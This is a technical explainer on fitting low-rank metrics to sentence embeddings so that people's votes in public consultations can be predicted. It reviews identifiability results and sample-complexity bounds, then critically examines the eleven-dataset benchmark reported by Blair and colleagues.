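Suppose an encoder has two outputs, stance and wording, and places three statements at A = (0, 0), B = (1, 1) and C = (2, 1). Ana and Ben care only about stance, and their ideal stances are 1 and 0. Each compares A with B and B with C. An analyst wrongly weights differences in wording ten times as heavily as differences in stance, so the analyst's squared distance is 0.1 × (difference in stance)² + (difference in wording)².

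| | Squared distance to A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, true metric | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ana, wrong metric, ideal point (−3.5, 1.4) | 3.185 | 2.185 | 3.185 |
| Ben, true metric | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Ben, wrong metric, ideal point (−13.5, 1.4) | 20.185 | 21.185 | 24.185 |

For each person, the two metrics give the same differences between the columns. The analyst would see a perfect fit and conclude that Ana and Ben hold extreme positions on an issue that hardly matters to them.

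With one more independent comparison per person, the metric can be determined. Of each person's d + 1 comparisons, d are needed to determine v and the remaining one restricts M, so D people are enough if their comparisons are sufficiently varied. With 768 dimensions, that means 295,296 people making 769 comparisons each.

Much smaller numbers are enough if the statements don't fill the whole space. Wang and colleagues consider statements that lie in a union of small subspaces, which might correspond to categories of items. Within a subspace of s dimensions, a person's comparisons depend on only s numbers, because any ideal point outside the subspace has a "phantom" ideal point inside it that gives the same answers. If the statements in the subspace are varied enough, s + 1 comparisons from each of s(s + 1)/2 people can determine the metric there. For five dimensions, that is six comparisons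 from each of 15 people.

The full metric can then be assembled from its restrictions to enough subspaces. A five-dimensional subspace supplies at most 15 of the D numbers, so an encoder with 768 outputs needs at least 19,687 such subspaces. A single consultation can't realistically cover that many, but an analyst who only wants to compare statements on one topic doesn't need the rest of the metric.

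Wang and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data with ten features and 80 one-dimensional subspaces, where at least 55 are needed. When choices were noisy rather than exact, two comparisons per person were enough to recover the metric well. The method still worked when statements lay slightly outside their subspaces, but the errors grew with distance. The experiments did not test whether embeddings of real statements lie in or near such subspaces.

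### What a limit on the rank changes

Suppose the analyst assumes that only one direction matters. The projection then has two weights, p for stance and q for wording, and each person's ideal point is a single number. On a line, two people's answers to the same comparison differ by twice the product of the distance between the people and the distance between the statements. Ana's and Ben's answers differ by 2 on both A and B (1 against −1) and B and C (−1 against −3), so the projected statements must be equally spaced. The gap from A to B is p + q and the gap from B to C is p, so q is zero. Ana's two answers then give p = 1 or p = −1, which are mirror images.

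The same four answers that fit every full-rank metric thus determine the rank-one projection, apart from a reflection. This is consistent with the theorem of Wang and colleagues. The full-rank metrics still fit the answers, but the analyst has excluded them by assuming rank one. With so few comparisons per person, a perfect fit is no evidence for that assumption, although accurate predictions of held-out votes can be.

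For noisy choices between two statements, Canal and colleagues bound the excess risk, which is how much worse the fitted model's average loss on new comparisons is than that of the best model of the same kind. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the bounds for N comparisons in total are

full rank: √((d² + Kd)/N)

rank r: √((dr + Kr)/N)

In the second bound, dr is roughly the number of parameters in the projection, and each person adds r more for their own position. When there are many people, they share the comparisons needed to learn the projection, so each person needs only about r. With 768 people and 768 dimensions, the numerators are 1,536 per person for full rank and 40 for rank 20. These figures show how the requirements scale. They aren't actual sample sizes, because they leave out the constants and the target excess risk, and halving that risk takes four times as many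 comparisons.

The low-rank bound also depends on demanding assumptions. Canal and colleagues draw the statements and ideal points from a normal distribution with the same variance in every direction, and they choose the people and pairs at random. The bound requires at least on the order of d² people, about 590,000 for this encoder, though Canal and colleagues believe that order d would be enough. It covers new comparisons among the same statements, but not comparisons involving statements written later.

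A hard limit on rank would make the optimisation problem non-convex, so the method instead limits the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of one large matrix containing M and all the v's side by side. This pushes everyone's v into the few dimensions that M uses. In simulations with ten features, ten people and a true rank of one, this gave better predictions than limiting the nuclear norm of M alone.

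*DIAL* (2026) contains a similar result for language models that judge pairs of answers. If the judges' scores lie in a shared low-dimensional space, and enough judges have made enough comparisons to determine that space, then another judge can be placed in it even with too few comparisons to determine its own scores. In a consultation, a few very active voters could therefore determine the projection for everyone else. This would reduce the number of votes needed, but the projection would miss any disagreement that exists only among people who vote little.

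### Predicting votes and recovering the metric

A projection that keeps only wording can predict well as long as wording and stance are correlated, so good predictions don't require the right metric.

Canal and colleagues therefore prove a separate theorem about recovery. It assumes that a true metric exists, that people's choices follow a known curve, such as the logistic one, and that there are at least D + d + 1 statements. The bound on the error in M depends on how evenly the statements fill the D + d dimensions described earlier. If the statements hardly vary in some direction, the bound becomes very large. For embeddings of length one it is infinite, because of the ambiguity about the identity matrix. Even in favourable cases, Canal and colleagues leave open how quickly the bound worsens as d grows.

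*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) gives a related bound on the error in score differences for models that learn a score for each item. The possible error grows when few comparisons connect one group of items to another. Despite such errors, two items are easier to rank correctly when the true difference between their scores is large. If the true difference between two statements is 3 and the model estimates 1, it still ranks them correctly. This is enough for choosing which of the two to show someone, but an analyst who clusters participants by distance could put them in the wrong groups.

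Canal and colleagues applied their method to 48 people's preferences among 37 colours, using three features: lightness, red against green, and blue against yellow. Recovery is realistic here because D + d + 1 is only 10. The fitted metric gave by far the most weight to lightness, in agreement with an earlier analysis of the same data, and it predicted choices much better than a metric with equal weights. One shared metric did slightly better than a separate metric for each person when there were fewer than about 20 comparisons per person. With more comparisons, the separate metrics did better, which suggests that people don't all weigh the features in the same way.

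### The participant's own text as a known ideal point

Blair and colleagues avoid most of this difficulty by using a participant's own text as the ideal point u, which leaves M as the only unknown in the formula. Wang and colleagues note that the problem then becomes learning a metric from triplets with a known reference point, which researchers had already studied. The table shows the number of free parameters for an encoder with 768 outputs.

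| | Shared by everyone | Added by each person |
|---|---|---|
| Full-rank metric, unknown ideal points | 295,296 | 768 |
| Rank-20 metric, unknown ideal points | 15,170 | 20 |
| Full-rank metric, ideal points from texts | 295,296 | 0 |
| Rank-20 metric, ideal points from texts | 15,170 | 0 |

Since no comparisons are needed to find the ideal point, even a participant with one triplet provides information about the metric. Suppose Ana has written a text at (1, 0). Under the wrong metric from the earlier example, its squared distance is 0.1 to A and 1 to B, so the analyst would predict that she prefers A. She actually prefers B, and this one answer is evidence against the metric because the analyst can't move her ideal point to explain it.

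The disadvantage is that errors in the ideal points now affect the metric. If Ana's text describes her view badly, the fitting procedure may change the projection for everyone to fit her votes. If her ideal point were free, the procedure could move that point instead.

Jain, Mason and Nowak (2017) prove in *Learning Low-Dimensional Metrics* that for N random triplets the excess risk is at most of order √(dr/N), apart from logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features and r is the rank of the metric. This bound no longer has a term for the number of people. They also prove that no method can do better in general, again apart from logarithmic factors, even if the metric uses only a few of the features. In their simulations, the number of triplets needed for a given accuracy grew in proportion to both d, from 10 to 100, and r, from 1 to 10.

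For a rank-20 projection of 768 numbers, dr is 15,360. This figure is not directly comparable to the more than a million triplets from Bowling Green, because those reuse the same votes many times, while Jain and colleagues draw each triplet independently from all possible triplets. Their calculation also assumes that the embeddings spread evenly in all directions and that there are more than about d log d texts, or roughly 5,100 for this encoder.

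*Metric Learning in an RKHS* (Tatli, Chen and colleagues, 2025) drops the requirement of having more texts than dimensions and extends the theory to nonlinear maps. The method expands each embedding into a longer list of features, such as all products of two coordinates, then applies a linear map to the list. The list can be infinite because a kernel function calculates the necessary inner products without writing it out. Each triplet in the theory consists of newly drawn texts, so the bound applies to future texts of the same kind, but it still assumes that the triplets are independent.

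Their bound on the excess risk is of order λ/√N, where N is the number of triplets, λ is the analyst's limit on the size of the metric, and the features have bounded length. The number of features does not appear in the bound. An ordinary linear map with λ proportional to d needs about d² triplets. If the true map keeps only k of the products of coordinates, a limit based on the nuclear norm reduces the requirement to about k² log k. If all the products matter, the requirement is about d⁴ log d, and d⁴ alone is 350 billion for d = 768. A nonlinear map is therefore practical only with a strict limit on its size. In their simulations with one kind of kernel, reaching 70% accuracy took about 1,000 triplets when the true rank was 2 and about 5,000 when it was 10.

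Such bounds help explain why a projection can be useful even when it is fitted to far fewer triplets than it has parameters. A strong penalty limits the influence of most of the 15,170 parameters, and in Blair and colleagues' tests, accuracy stopped improving at about 1,000 triplets per topic. A projection fitted to that many triplets can predict well, but most of its entries must reflect the penalty more than the votes.

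### Directions in which the texts don't differ

In five of the eleven datasets, the anchors and statements together number fewer than 768, even before Blair and colleagues set aside participants for testing. The conversation about a universal basic income in New Zealand has 15 anchors and 51 statements, or 66 texts in total. The differences between these texts span at most 65 dimensions, so there are at least 703 directions in which the texts don't differ.

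Each column of L has a part inside the span of these differences and a part at right angles to it. The second part has no effect on the distance between any two of the 66 texts, so the votes can't determine it. The penalty on the squared entries of L includes both parts, so the total is smallest when the second part is zero. At rank 20, the votes can influence at most 65 × 20 = 1,300 of the 15,360 numbers that describe L, and the penalty alone sets the other 14,060 to zero.

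Tatli and colleagues prove a similar result for their method, which uses a fixed limit on the size of the map instead of a penalty. Any map within the limit that agrees with their solution on the span of the data fits equally well, and they choose the one that does not depend on anything outside the span. Without a penalty or a limit, the result depends on how training starts. Each gradient step changes the columns of L only along differences between texts, so the part outside the span keeps its small random starting values. A penalty shrinks those values a little at every step, but some may remain if training stops early.

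Triplets can also leave the metric undetermined inside the span. Jain and colleagues show that adding the same amount to every squared distance between different texts doesn't change comparisons between those distances. When there are no more texts than dimensions and the embeddings are linearly independent, some metric puts all the texts at equal distances from one another, so adding it to M increases every squared distance by the same amount. For 66 texts, such a metric has rank at least 65, so a rank limit of 20 excludes it.

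The penalty's choice of L affects where new statements are placed. Suppose a new statement is the first in the conversation about basic income to mention inflation. Its embedding may have a component outside the span of the earlier ones. The projection ignores that component and places the statement by its resemblance to the earlier texts. This works if the mention of inflation is a detail, but if inflation divides the participants, the prediction will miss the division until they have voted on such statements and the analyst has refitted L. An analyst can check for this risk without any votes by subtracting the average earlier embedding from the new one and calculating the share of the remaining squared length that lies outside the span. If the share is large, the predicted position depends heavily on the assumption that unfamiliar directions don't matter.

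## When the projection preserves preferences

A rank-20 projection of a 768-number embedding discards at least 748 directions. Whether this loses anything important depends on how the organiser uses the result. Choosing which statement to show Ana next requires only the order in which she would rank the candidates. Predicting how many people will agree with a draft summary requires distances that are comparable across people, so that a statement at distance 1 from Ana is as acceptable to her as one at distance 1 from Ben is to him. Grouping like-minded people requires correct distances between the people themselves. A projection can preserve every person's ranking without meeting either of the last two requirements.

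### What one person's comparisons leave open

Some people agree with anything that goes roughly in their direction, while others agree only with a close match. We can add this to the distance model by giving each person i their own threshold τᵢ, so that the log-odds of agreeing with a statement at x are τᵢ − ‖uᵢ − x‖². When the same person compares statements p and n, the threshold cancels:

(τᵢ − ‖uᵢ − p‖²) − (τᵢ − ‖uᵢ − n‖²) = ‖uᵢ − n‖² − ‖uᵢ − p‖²

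Triplets therefore contain no information about the size of anyone's threshold. Suppose Ana and Ben both have their ideal point at 0 and vote without randomness.

| Position of statement | Squared distance | Ana (threshold 6) | Ben (threshold 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | agree | agree |
| 2 | 4 | agree | disagree |
| 3 | 9 | disagree | disagree |

Each person's votes yield two triplets, and distance orders all four correctly. But the middle statement is equally far from both people, and only Ana agrees with it, so no single threshold can predict everyone's votes. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025) contains a general version of this result for tables of yes and no answers. Scores put every row's yeses above its noes exactly when each row has its own threshold that separates them. Requiring the same threshold for all rows is stricter. To predict votes,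 an analyst can estimate a threshold for each person from the original votes. Ana's votes show that hers is between 4 and 9.

Correct rankings also don't determine which people are closest to each other. Suppose Ana is at (2, 1), Ben at (2, −1) and Chloe at (3.5, 1), where the coordinates measure support for higher taxes and for more fishing. They rank four statements, which call for higher taxes (1, 0), lower taxes (−1, 0), more fishing (0, 1) and less fishing (0, −1). If both subjects count equally, Ana and Chloe rank the statements identically, while Ben reverses the two on fishing. Ana is 1.5 from Chloe and 2 from Ben. If the analyst's metric instead gives squared differences over taxes four times the weight, nobody's ranking changes, but Ana is now 3 from Chloe and still 2 from Ben. An organiser who relied on these distances would group Ana with Ben rather than Chloe.

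The Bradley-Terry model partly protects against this because it uses the size of the margin as well as its sign. Under the true metric, Ana prefers the statement on higher taxes to the one on more fishing by a margin of 2, which gives an 88% chance that she chooses it. Under the distorted metric, the margin is 11, and she should almost never choose the other. If people like Ana sometimes do, the loss on those triplets is large, and training reduces the weight on taxes. Blair and colleagues mention this effect and also compare their distances with ratings and clusters. But the protection depends on how well the logistic curve describes the variation in people's choices, and triplet accuracy doesn't measure it.

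### Rankings that fit into a few dimensions

The projection can reproduce everyone's ranking only if some arrangement of people and statements in r dimensions does. Here is a small case in which one dimension isn't enough:

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | dogs | cats | rabbits |
| Ben | cats | rabbits | dogs |
| Chloe | rabbits | dogs | cats |

If we place the three animals on a line, one of them must be in the middle. Wherever a person is on the line, the middle animal is nearer to them than at least one of the others, so it can't be anyone's last choice. But each animal is somebody's last choice, so none of them can go in the middle. In a plane, the animals can form a triangle, with each person near their favourite corner and slightly towards their second choice.

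Rankings that come from a line are always single-peaked, meaning that a person likes options less as they move away from the favourite in either direction. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) proves this and gives an example of single-peaked rankings that do not fit on a line. The rankings cover six options and are single-peaked only in the order a, b, c, d, e, f or its reverse. One person prefers e to a and b to c, so they must be to the right of the midpoint of a and e and to the left of the midpoint of b and c. If the letters stand for positions, this requires a + e < b + c. Two other people's preferences require c + d < a + f and b + f < d + e. Adding the three inequalities gives the sum of all six letters on both sides, which is a contradiction.

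Bogomolnaia and Laslier (2004), in *Euclidean preferences*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2007, asked how many dimensions are enough for any rankings of m statements by n people. If the rankings may contain ties, the answer is

d ≥ min(n, m − 1)

With fewer than min(n, m − 1) dimensions, some sets of rankings don't fit. If nobody has ties, that many dimensions are still enough, but one fewer is sometimes enough too. This can happen only when there are fewer people than statements. For example, *2-Dimensional Euclidean Preferences* (2022) finds that three people's strict rankings always fit in a plane if there are at most seven statements, but not always if there are eight.

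The version with ties requires more than triplets do. *Recognising Multidimensional Euclidean Preferences* (2016) explains that Bogomolnaia and Laslier require a person who is indifferent between two statements to be exactly equally far from both. When Ben agrees with two statements, they form no triplet, so the projection may put either one closer to him.

For strict rankings of m statements by n people, min(n, m − 1) dimensions are enough because either number is sufficient on its own. With m − 1 dimensions, we can put the statements at the corners of a triangle, a tetrahedron or the equivalent in more dimensions, and find a point that produces each possible ranking. With n dimensions, we can give each person an axis. On Ana's axis, her first choice is at −1, her second at −2 and so on, and Ana is far out on the positive side. Differences along her axis then outweigh differences along the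 others, so the statements closest to her are the ones she ranks highest. This second arrangement fits everyone's ranking perfectly, but it doesn't explain the rankings because the coordinates only restate them.

For 332 people and 128 statements, min(n, m − 1) is 127, so a 20-dimensional space can't represent every possible set of rankings. *Error in the Euclidean Preference Model* shows that if k people rank k options in a cycle, as in the pet example, no space of k − 2 or fewer dimensions can represent their rankings. It also gives a lower bound on the probability of such cycles when people rank options at random. With ten people and nine options, the chance that no line fits such random rankings is at least 92%. In 20 dimensions, the same obstacle requires 22 people to rank 22 of the statements in a complete cycle, which seems unlikely in a real consultation. There may be other obstacles,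 though, and checking whether a given set of rankings fits is computationally intractable in general.

People don't rank options at random, so these results are weak evidence of how well actual preferences fit. *Euclidean revealed preferences* (2013) tested the spatial model on votes in three US national elections and strongly rejected it in all three. It also considered a version with an unobserved dimension of "valence", a quality such as competence that appeals to voters whatever their position. A model that is rejected as exact can still be a good approximation, and a projection can be useful even if it gets some triplets wrong.

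### An encoder that separates stances along straight lines

Bogomolnaia and Laslier's theorem lets us put people and statements anywhere. A projection is much more constrained, because the encoder has already placed all the texts and L can only stretch, rotate and flatten that arrangement. If the encoder gives two opposed statements the same embedding, no projection can separate them. If their embeddings differ slightly, L has to magnify the difference to separate them, which also magnifies every irrelevant difference in the same direction.

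Even if an encoder separates all the texts, a linear map may not be able to recover preferences from its output. Suppose the encoder outputs two numbers. The first is 1 for the word "legal" and −1 for "illegal". The second is 1 if the sentence has no "not" and −1 if it has one. The last column of the table shows the weighted sum of these numbers, with weights 1 and −1.

| Text | Stance | Embedding | After projection |
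|---|---|---|---|
| It should be legal (Ana) | for | (1, 1) | 0 |
| It should not be illegal | for | (−1, −1) | 0 |
| It should be illegal (Ben) | against | (−1, 1) | −2 |
| It should not be legal | against | (1, −1) | 2 |

This projection preserves Ana's preferences. The other text in favour has the same position as hers, and both texts against are 2 away. It fails for Ben, who is 4 away from the text he agrees with but only 2 from each text he rejects. With weights of 1 and 1, the projection would preserve Ben's preferences but not Ana's.

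No other linear map, of any rank, works for both Ana and Ben. Let the metric matrix have diagonal entries p and s and off-diagonal entry q. With all squared distances divided by 4, Ana's distance to the other text in favour is p + s + 2q, Ben's to the other text against is p + s − 2q, and each person's distances to the two texts they reject are p and s. To order the texts correctly for both people, the map must make p + s + 2q and p + s − 2q smaller than both p and s. The average of those two sums, p + s, would then be smaller than p, which is impossible because s can't be negative.

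If the encoder had a third output equal to the product of the first two, L could keep only that output. Real encoders combine words nonlinearly before they produce an embedding, so they may well have an output like this. Whether they do for a particular topic has to be tested.

### Texts that reveal what people want

Even a perfect metric can give wrong rankings if the participant's text projects to the wrong point. Suppose statements about dogs lie on a line from −1 to 1 and Ben's ideal is −1, but his comment on rabbits projects to 0.2. The squared distance from his comment is 1.44 to a statement at −1 and 0.64 to a statement at 1. The projection therefore predicts that he prefers the statement at 1, which is the one he likes least.

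The projected anchor doesn't have to match the true ideal point exactly. For these two statements, any position below 0 gives the correct order, because 0 is halfway between them. In general, if the projected anchor differs from the true ideal point by h, the margin changes by 2h·(p − n), where p and n are now the projected positions of the preferred statement and the other one. The size of this change is at most twice the size of the error times the distance between the statements. Here the limit is 2 × 1.2 × 2 = 4.8, enough to turn a true margin of 4 into −0.8. An error at right angles to the line between the statements doesn't affect their order.

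Blair and colleagues examined how often weak anchors cause mistakes by having GPT-4o classify 913 triplets that a retrained version of their encoder had ordered wrongly. It attributed 20.5% of these errors to the participant's text containing too little information. The share was 73% in the Bowling Green conversation on Polis, where comments are short, but 6% in surveys that asked for longer opinions. These are one language model's judgements, but such a large gap between short and long texts is plausible. Blair and colleagues point out that no embedding can solve this problem, and suggest encouraging participants to write more or helping them express their views.

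### One metric for everyone

People can want the same things and still disagree about which of them matters most. Suppose Ana and Ben write identical texts in favour of higher taxes and more fishing, at (1, 1). Statement A, at (1, −1), supports higher taxes but less fishing. Statement B, at (−1, 1), supports lower taxes and more fishing. If Ana counts squared differences over taxes four times and Ben does the same for fishing, their squared distances are as follows:

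| | To A | To B |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 16 |
| Ben | 16 | 4 |

Ana prefers A and Ben prefers B, but their texts are identical, so the projection has to predict the same order for both. In a test on colours by Canal and colleagues, separate metrics predicted better once each person had made enough comparisons, which suggests that such differences are real.

For rankings, people's metrics need to agree only up to a multiple. If Ben counted every difference three times as heavily as Ana, all his margins would be three times as large, but his ranking of the options would stay the same and his choices would be more consistent. Comparing his distances with Ana's would be misleading, though, since a squared distance of 1 would reduce his utility three times as much as hers.

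It can be hard to tell from votes whether people share a metric. If 100 people all write Ana's text and then split evenly between A and B, they might all give taxes and fishing equal weight, be indifferent between the two statements, and choose at random. Or half might always put taxes first and the other half fishing. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous answers to a single either-or question can't distinguish such lasting disagreement from noise.

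Asking people the same question twice can show whether their disagreement is lasting. If everyone answers yes or no at random with equal probability, a person's two answers differ half the time, just as the answers of two different people do. If everyone has a fixed opinion, nobody changes their answer. Saravanan and colleagues show that subtracting the rate at which people disagree with themselves from the rate at which they disagree with each other gives half the variance in people's stable leanings, measured on a scale from −1 to 1. They assume that a person's two answers are independent apart from that leaning, so people who remember and repeat their first answer would make disagreement look more lasting than it is.

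Their model contains no positions or metric, so it can't show why a split lasts. In the example, people might weigh the subjects differently, or they might have different ideal points that their identical texts don't reveal. Either would be a problem for a projection based on one text per person, and adding noise to the model wouldn't fix it.

### What the discarded directions contain

For a person and two statements, we can divide the true margin into a part that the projection keeps and a part that it drops:

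true margin = kept margin + (dropped squared distance to n − dropped squared distance to p)

The order doesn't change if the bracket is zero or too small to reverse the sign. The bracket can be zero even when people care deeply about a dropped direction, as long as the two statements have the same value there. For example, if every statement in a consultation accepts a minimum wage and they differ only on the amount, a projection can drop the direction that represents support for having one. A participant who opposes any minimum wage is equally far from every statement in that direction, so their ranking doesn't change. But dropping the direction makes the squared distances too small, so this participant looks more willing to agree than they are.

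The projection can fail to preserve preferences when someone writes a statement that differs in a dropped direction. Suppose the first coordinate is taxes, the second is fishing, and the projection keeps only taxes. Ana is at (1, 0). A new statement at (0.8, 0.9) is close to her on taxes but far from her on fishing. Another at (0.5, 0) is farther from her on taxes but matches her exactly on fishing. After the projection, their squared distances from Ana are 0.04 and 0.25, so she seems to prefer the first. If she cares equally about both subjects, the true squared distances are 0.85 and 0.25, and she prefers the second.

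### How much error the rankings can absorb

None of these conditions will hold exactly, so it helps to know how large an error can be before it changes a ranking. Let M be the true metric matrix and M̂ the estimate. Their difference has operator norm at most ε if, for every vector e,

|eᵀ(M̂ − M)e| ≤ ε‖e‖²

For symmetric matrices like these, this means no eigenvalue of the difference is larger than ε in absolute value. Embeddings of length one are at most 2 apart, so the difference e between two of them has ‖e‖² of at most 4. The error therefore changes each squared distance by at most 4ε. A margin is the difference between two squared distances, which could change in opposite directions, so the margin changes by at most 8ε. Every pair of statements with a true margin above 8ε keeps its order.

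If ε is 0.1, this preserves the order of every pair with a margin above 0.8. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the person would choose the preferred statement in such a pair more than 69% of the time. The order might change only for pairs about which the person is less decided.

The bound is often too cautious, because texts on one topic are usually much closer together than opposite points on a sphere. In the legal example, the cosines of 0.87 and 0.82 correspond to squared distances of 0.26 and 0.36, so the error can change the margin by at most 0.62ε. At ε = 0.1, this limit is 0.062 instead of 0.8.

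Suppose the projection's only error is that it drops the directions with the smallest eigenvalues of M. Then ε is the largest eigenvalue it drops, which is the 21st largest overall for a rank-20 projection. Squared distances can only shrink, so both distances in a margin move in the same direction, and a true margin above 4ε is enough to preserve the preference.

The same calculation applies to distances between people. If the squared distance between any two people in the same group is more than 8ε smaller than the squared distance between any two people in different groups, everyone remains closer to the members of their own group than to anyone else. If a person's threshold is known, a predicted vote can change only when the squared distance is within 4ε of that threshold. A small error in M therefore preserves the rankings, groups and predicted votes an organiser might need, whereas a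 high triplet accuracy guarantees only rankings.

The rankings can be correct even when ε is large. For example, if M̂ is exactly twice M, every ranking is correct, but ε may be large. An analyst who cares only about rankings can therefore rescale M̂ before comparing it with M.

In practice, M is unknown, so ε can't be calculated. Existing theorems on metric recovery can give an upper bound under their own assumptions. Wang and colleagues, for instance, bound the Frobenius norm of the error in M, which is never smaller than the operator norm. A more practical check is to fit the projection separately to two halves of the participants. If the operator norm of the difference between the two metrics is 0.6, at least one of them must have an error of 0.3 or more. A small difference doesn't show that both errors are small, because both halves could contain the same misleading correlation between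 wording and stance and give the same wrong metric.

### Why random projections keep the wrong distances

According to the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma of 1984, a random linear map can reduce n points to a number of dimensions proportional to log(n)/δ² and, with high probability, keep every squared distance between them within a fraction δ of its original value. Choosing the map requires no votes, and the number of dimensions needed doesn't depend on how many the points originally had.

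This guarantee is useful if the original distances are the right ones. In the legal example, the squared distance from the starting text is 0.26 to the reversed version and 0.36 to the reworded one. If a random projection keeps both within 10%, the reversed text ends up at most 0.286 away and the reworded one at least 0.324, so the reversed text is still wrongly placed closer. A random projection reduces differences in stance and wording by about the same proportion. The projection that Blair and colleagues fitted to votes corrects the order because it changes these distances drastically.

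Twenty dimensions are also too few for a random map to be very accurate. If its weights are independent draws from a normal distribution, the typical error in a squared distance is √(2/20), or about 32%. Such errors could reverse the order of the two distances in the legal example, but only by chance, since they are unrelated to stance.

A projection that keeps all distances approximately right may not preserve every comparison between them, because small errors can reverse the order of two nearly equal distances. *Provable Accuracy Collapse in Embedding-Based Representations under Dimensionality Mismatch* (2026) treats preserving distances and preserving comparisons as separate tasks and studies the second. *Dimension-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Contrastive Embeddings for Triplets, Terminals & Top-k Nearest Neighbors* (2023) proves that, for a large collection of n items, preserving the order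 of every triplet can take about n/2 dimensions in the worst case. For 10,000 texts, that is about 5,000 dimensions, far more than sentence-T5-XL's 768. However, this worst case requires preserving even near-ties, and someone who is almost indifferent between two statements loses little if the projection swaps them.

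## Tests on the votes of people held out of the fit

Blair and colleagues fitted a projection to each of eleven datasets and tested it on participants whose votes were not used in the fit. Averaged over the datasets, the projection ordered 77.6% of the test triplets correctly, compared with 65.2% for cosine similarity on the unmodified encoder and 50% for guessing. The projection therefore captures something in the votes that also holds for other people. Some of the improvement could come from learning which statements almost everyone likes, so it is less clear how much comes from matching statements to individual views.

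### Eleven datasets from three platforms

The benchmark covers 1,462 participants, 3,958 statements and 1,458,991 triplets. Three of its datasets come from surveys for research on generative social choice, in which a language model writes statements to represent a group. Participants wrote about abortion or personalised chatbots and rated five, six or ten generated statements from 0 to 6. Another three come from Remesh, where participants answered an open question and then voted agree or disagree on other people's answers. The remaining five are Polis conversations. The texts range from short Polis comments to survey answers of several paragraphs.

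Blair and colleagues kept 442 people, about 30% of the total, in test groups separate from the training and validation groups. The scorer receives only what these people wrote, and their votes are used only to check the predicted order.

| Dataset | Participants (test group) | Statements | Cosine, unmodified encoder | Rank-20 projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey: abortion, first group | 100 (30) | 5 | 81.1% | 88.3% |
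| Survey: abortion, second group | 100 (30) | 10 | 70.5% | 85.5% |
| Survey: chatbots | 100 (30) | 6 | 69.7% | 76.7% |
| Remesh: campus protests | 298 (90) | 1,011 | 65.8% | 76.9% |
| Remesh: foreign intervention | 289 (87) | 764 | 61.1% | 67.0% |
| Remesh: right to assemble | 295 (89) | 1,274 | 69.9% | 74.9% |
| Polis: Seattle minimum wage | 13 (4) | 29 | 60.7% | 74.6% |
| Polis: Bowling Green | 222 (67) | 607 | 57.6% | 72.2% |
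| Polis: Brexit | 11 (4) | 50 | 56.4% | 83.4% |
| Polis: Canadian electoral reform | 19 (6) | 151 | 55.5% | 75.7% |
| Polis: basic income | 15 (5) | 51 | 69.2% | 78.4% |
| Average of the datasets | | | 65.2% | 77.6% |

The projection did better on all eleven datasets, by between 5 and 27 percentage points.

The 65.2% baseline comes from sentence-T5-XL, the best of the 25 existing encoders that Blair and colleagues tried. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large reached 62.9%, and the weakest encoder got 52.7%, barely better than guessing. Even an encoder that other researchers had trained to separate opposing stances reached only 58.5%. According to its Sentence Transformers documentation page, sentence-T5-XL is good at judging sentence similarity but weaker at search. Many of the other encoders were built for search, which may be one reason they did worse.

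The unmodified encoder's distances contain some information about agreement. Blair and colleagues sorted participant-statement pairs from the Remesh and Polis data into five equal groups by cosine similarity. For all four encoders they checked, the approval rate rose with each step up in similarity, and was 15 to 20 percentage points higher in the most similar group than in the least similar.

Blair and colleagues also retrained sentence-T5-XL on synthetic opinions instead of participants' votes. Cosine similarity on the retrained encoder got 68.6% of the natural triplets right, so an organiser could get 3.4 of the 12.4 points without collecting votes on the topic. They take the remaining gap as a sign that preferences have a topic-specific component that only votes on that topic can reveal. But votes also reveal which statements are popular, which could explain part of the gap.

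### How many dimensions and triplets the projection needs

Blair and colleagues repeated the test with seven different ranks:

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70.1% | 72.9% | 75.4% | 77.1% | 77.6% | 77.1% | 77.3% |

One dimension is enough to beat cosine similarity on the retrained encoder, and beyond ten dimensions the accuracy hardly changes. These accuracies appear to be from the test groups, since the value at rank 20 is the same as the main result. If Blair and colleagues chose rank 20 by looking at this curve, the main result is too high, but only slightly, because the curve is so flat there.

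The curve doesn't show that people's opinions have ten or twenty dimensions. In the first abortion survey, everyone rated the same five statements, whose positions span at most four dimensions. Any direction perpendicular to those four adds the same amount to a participant's squared distance from all five statements, so it can't affect their order. Four dimensions can therefore reproduce every ranking that a rank-20 projection gives on this survey. By the same argument, the limit is five dimensions for the chatbot survey and nine for the second abortion survey. Any need for more than nine dimensions must come from Remesh and Polis, where participants raised many different points.

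In the surveys of the American public described earlier, extra dimensions didn't help at all. One difference is that the models fitted to those surveys learned positions directly from votes, while a projection infers them from an embedding. Some of the projection's extra directions may represent political disagreements. Others may correct for how the encoder represents those disagreements, or reflect which statements people generally like.

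Blair and colleagues also varied the number of training triplets at rank 20. About 50 per topic were enough, on average, to beat the retrained encoder's 68.6%. This is encouraging for small consultations, but the number of votes needed to make 50 triplets depends on who cast them. Each triplet uses two votes, so 50 triplets drawn from a large group could contain up to 100 votes. One person who agrees with five statements and disagrees with ten supplies 50 triplets from only 15 votes. A projection fitted only to that person would probably do much worse, because it would have no information about where people disagree with each other. The count also probably leaves out the votes in the validation group, which an organiser would need to choose the penalty.

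### Nineteen people with a third of the weight

The Bowling Green conversation supplies about 93% of the triplets, so a benchmark that pooled them all would mostly measure accuracy on that conversation. Blair and colleagues instead average the accuracies of the eleven datasets, which gives each dataset the same weight. The test groups for Seattle, Brexit, Canada and basic income have only 19 people in total, about 4% of the test participants, but these four datasets make up 36% of the average.

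The datasets with very small test groups show some of the largest improvements. Without them, the average rises from 68.0% with cosine similarity to 77.4% with the projection, a gain of 9.4 points instead of 12.4. Weighting each dataset's gain by the size of its test group also gives 9.4. The projection still does considerably better than cosine similarity, but about a quarter of the reported gain comes from giving very small groups as much weight as large ones.

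With so few people, the result for a single conversation is very uncertain. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 15 points across participants, the mean of four people has a standard error of 7.5 points. When Blair and colleagues fitted the projection to the retrained encoder instead, accuracy rose from 83.4% to 91.5% for Brexit and fell from 78.4% to 72.1% for basic income. The average over all eleven datasets hardly changed, from 77.6% to 78.0%.

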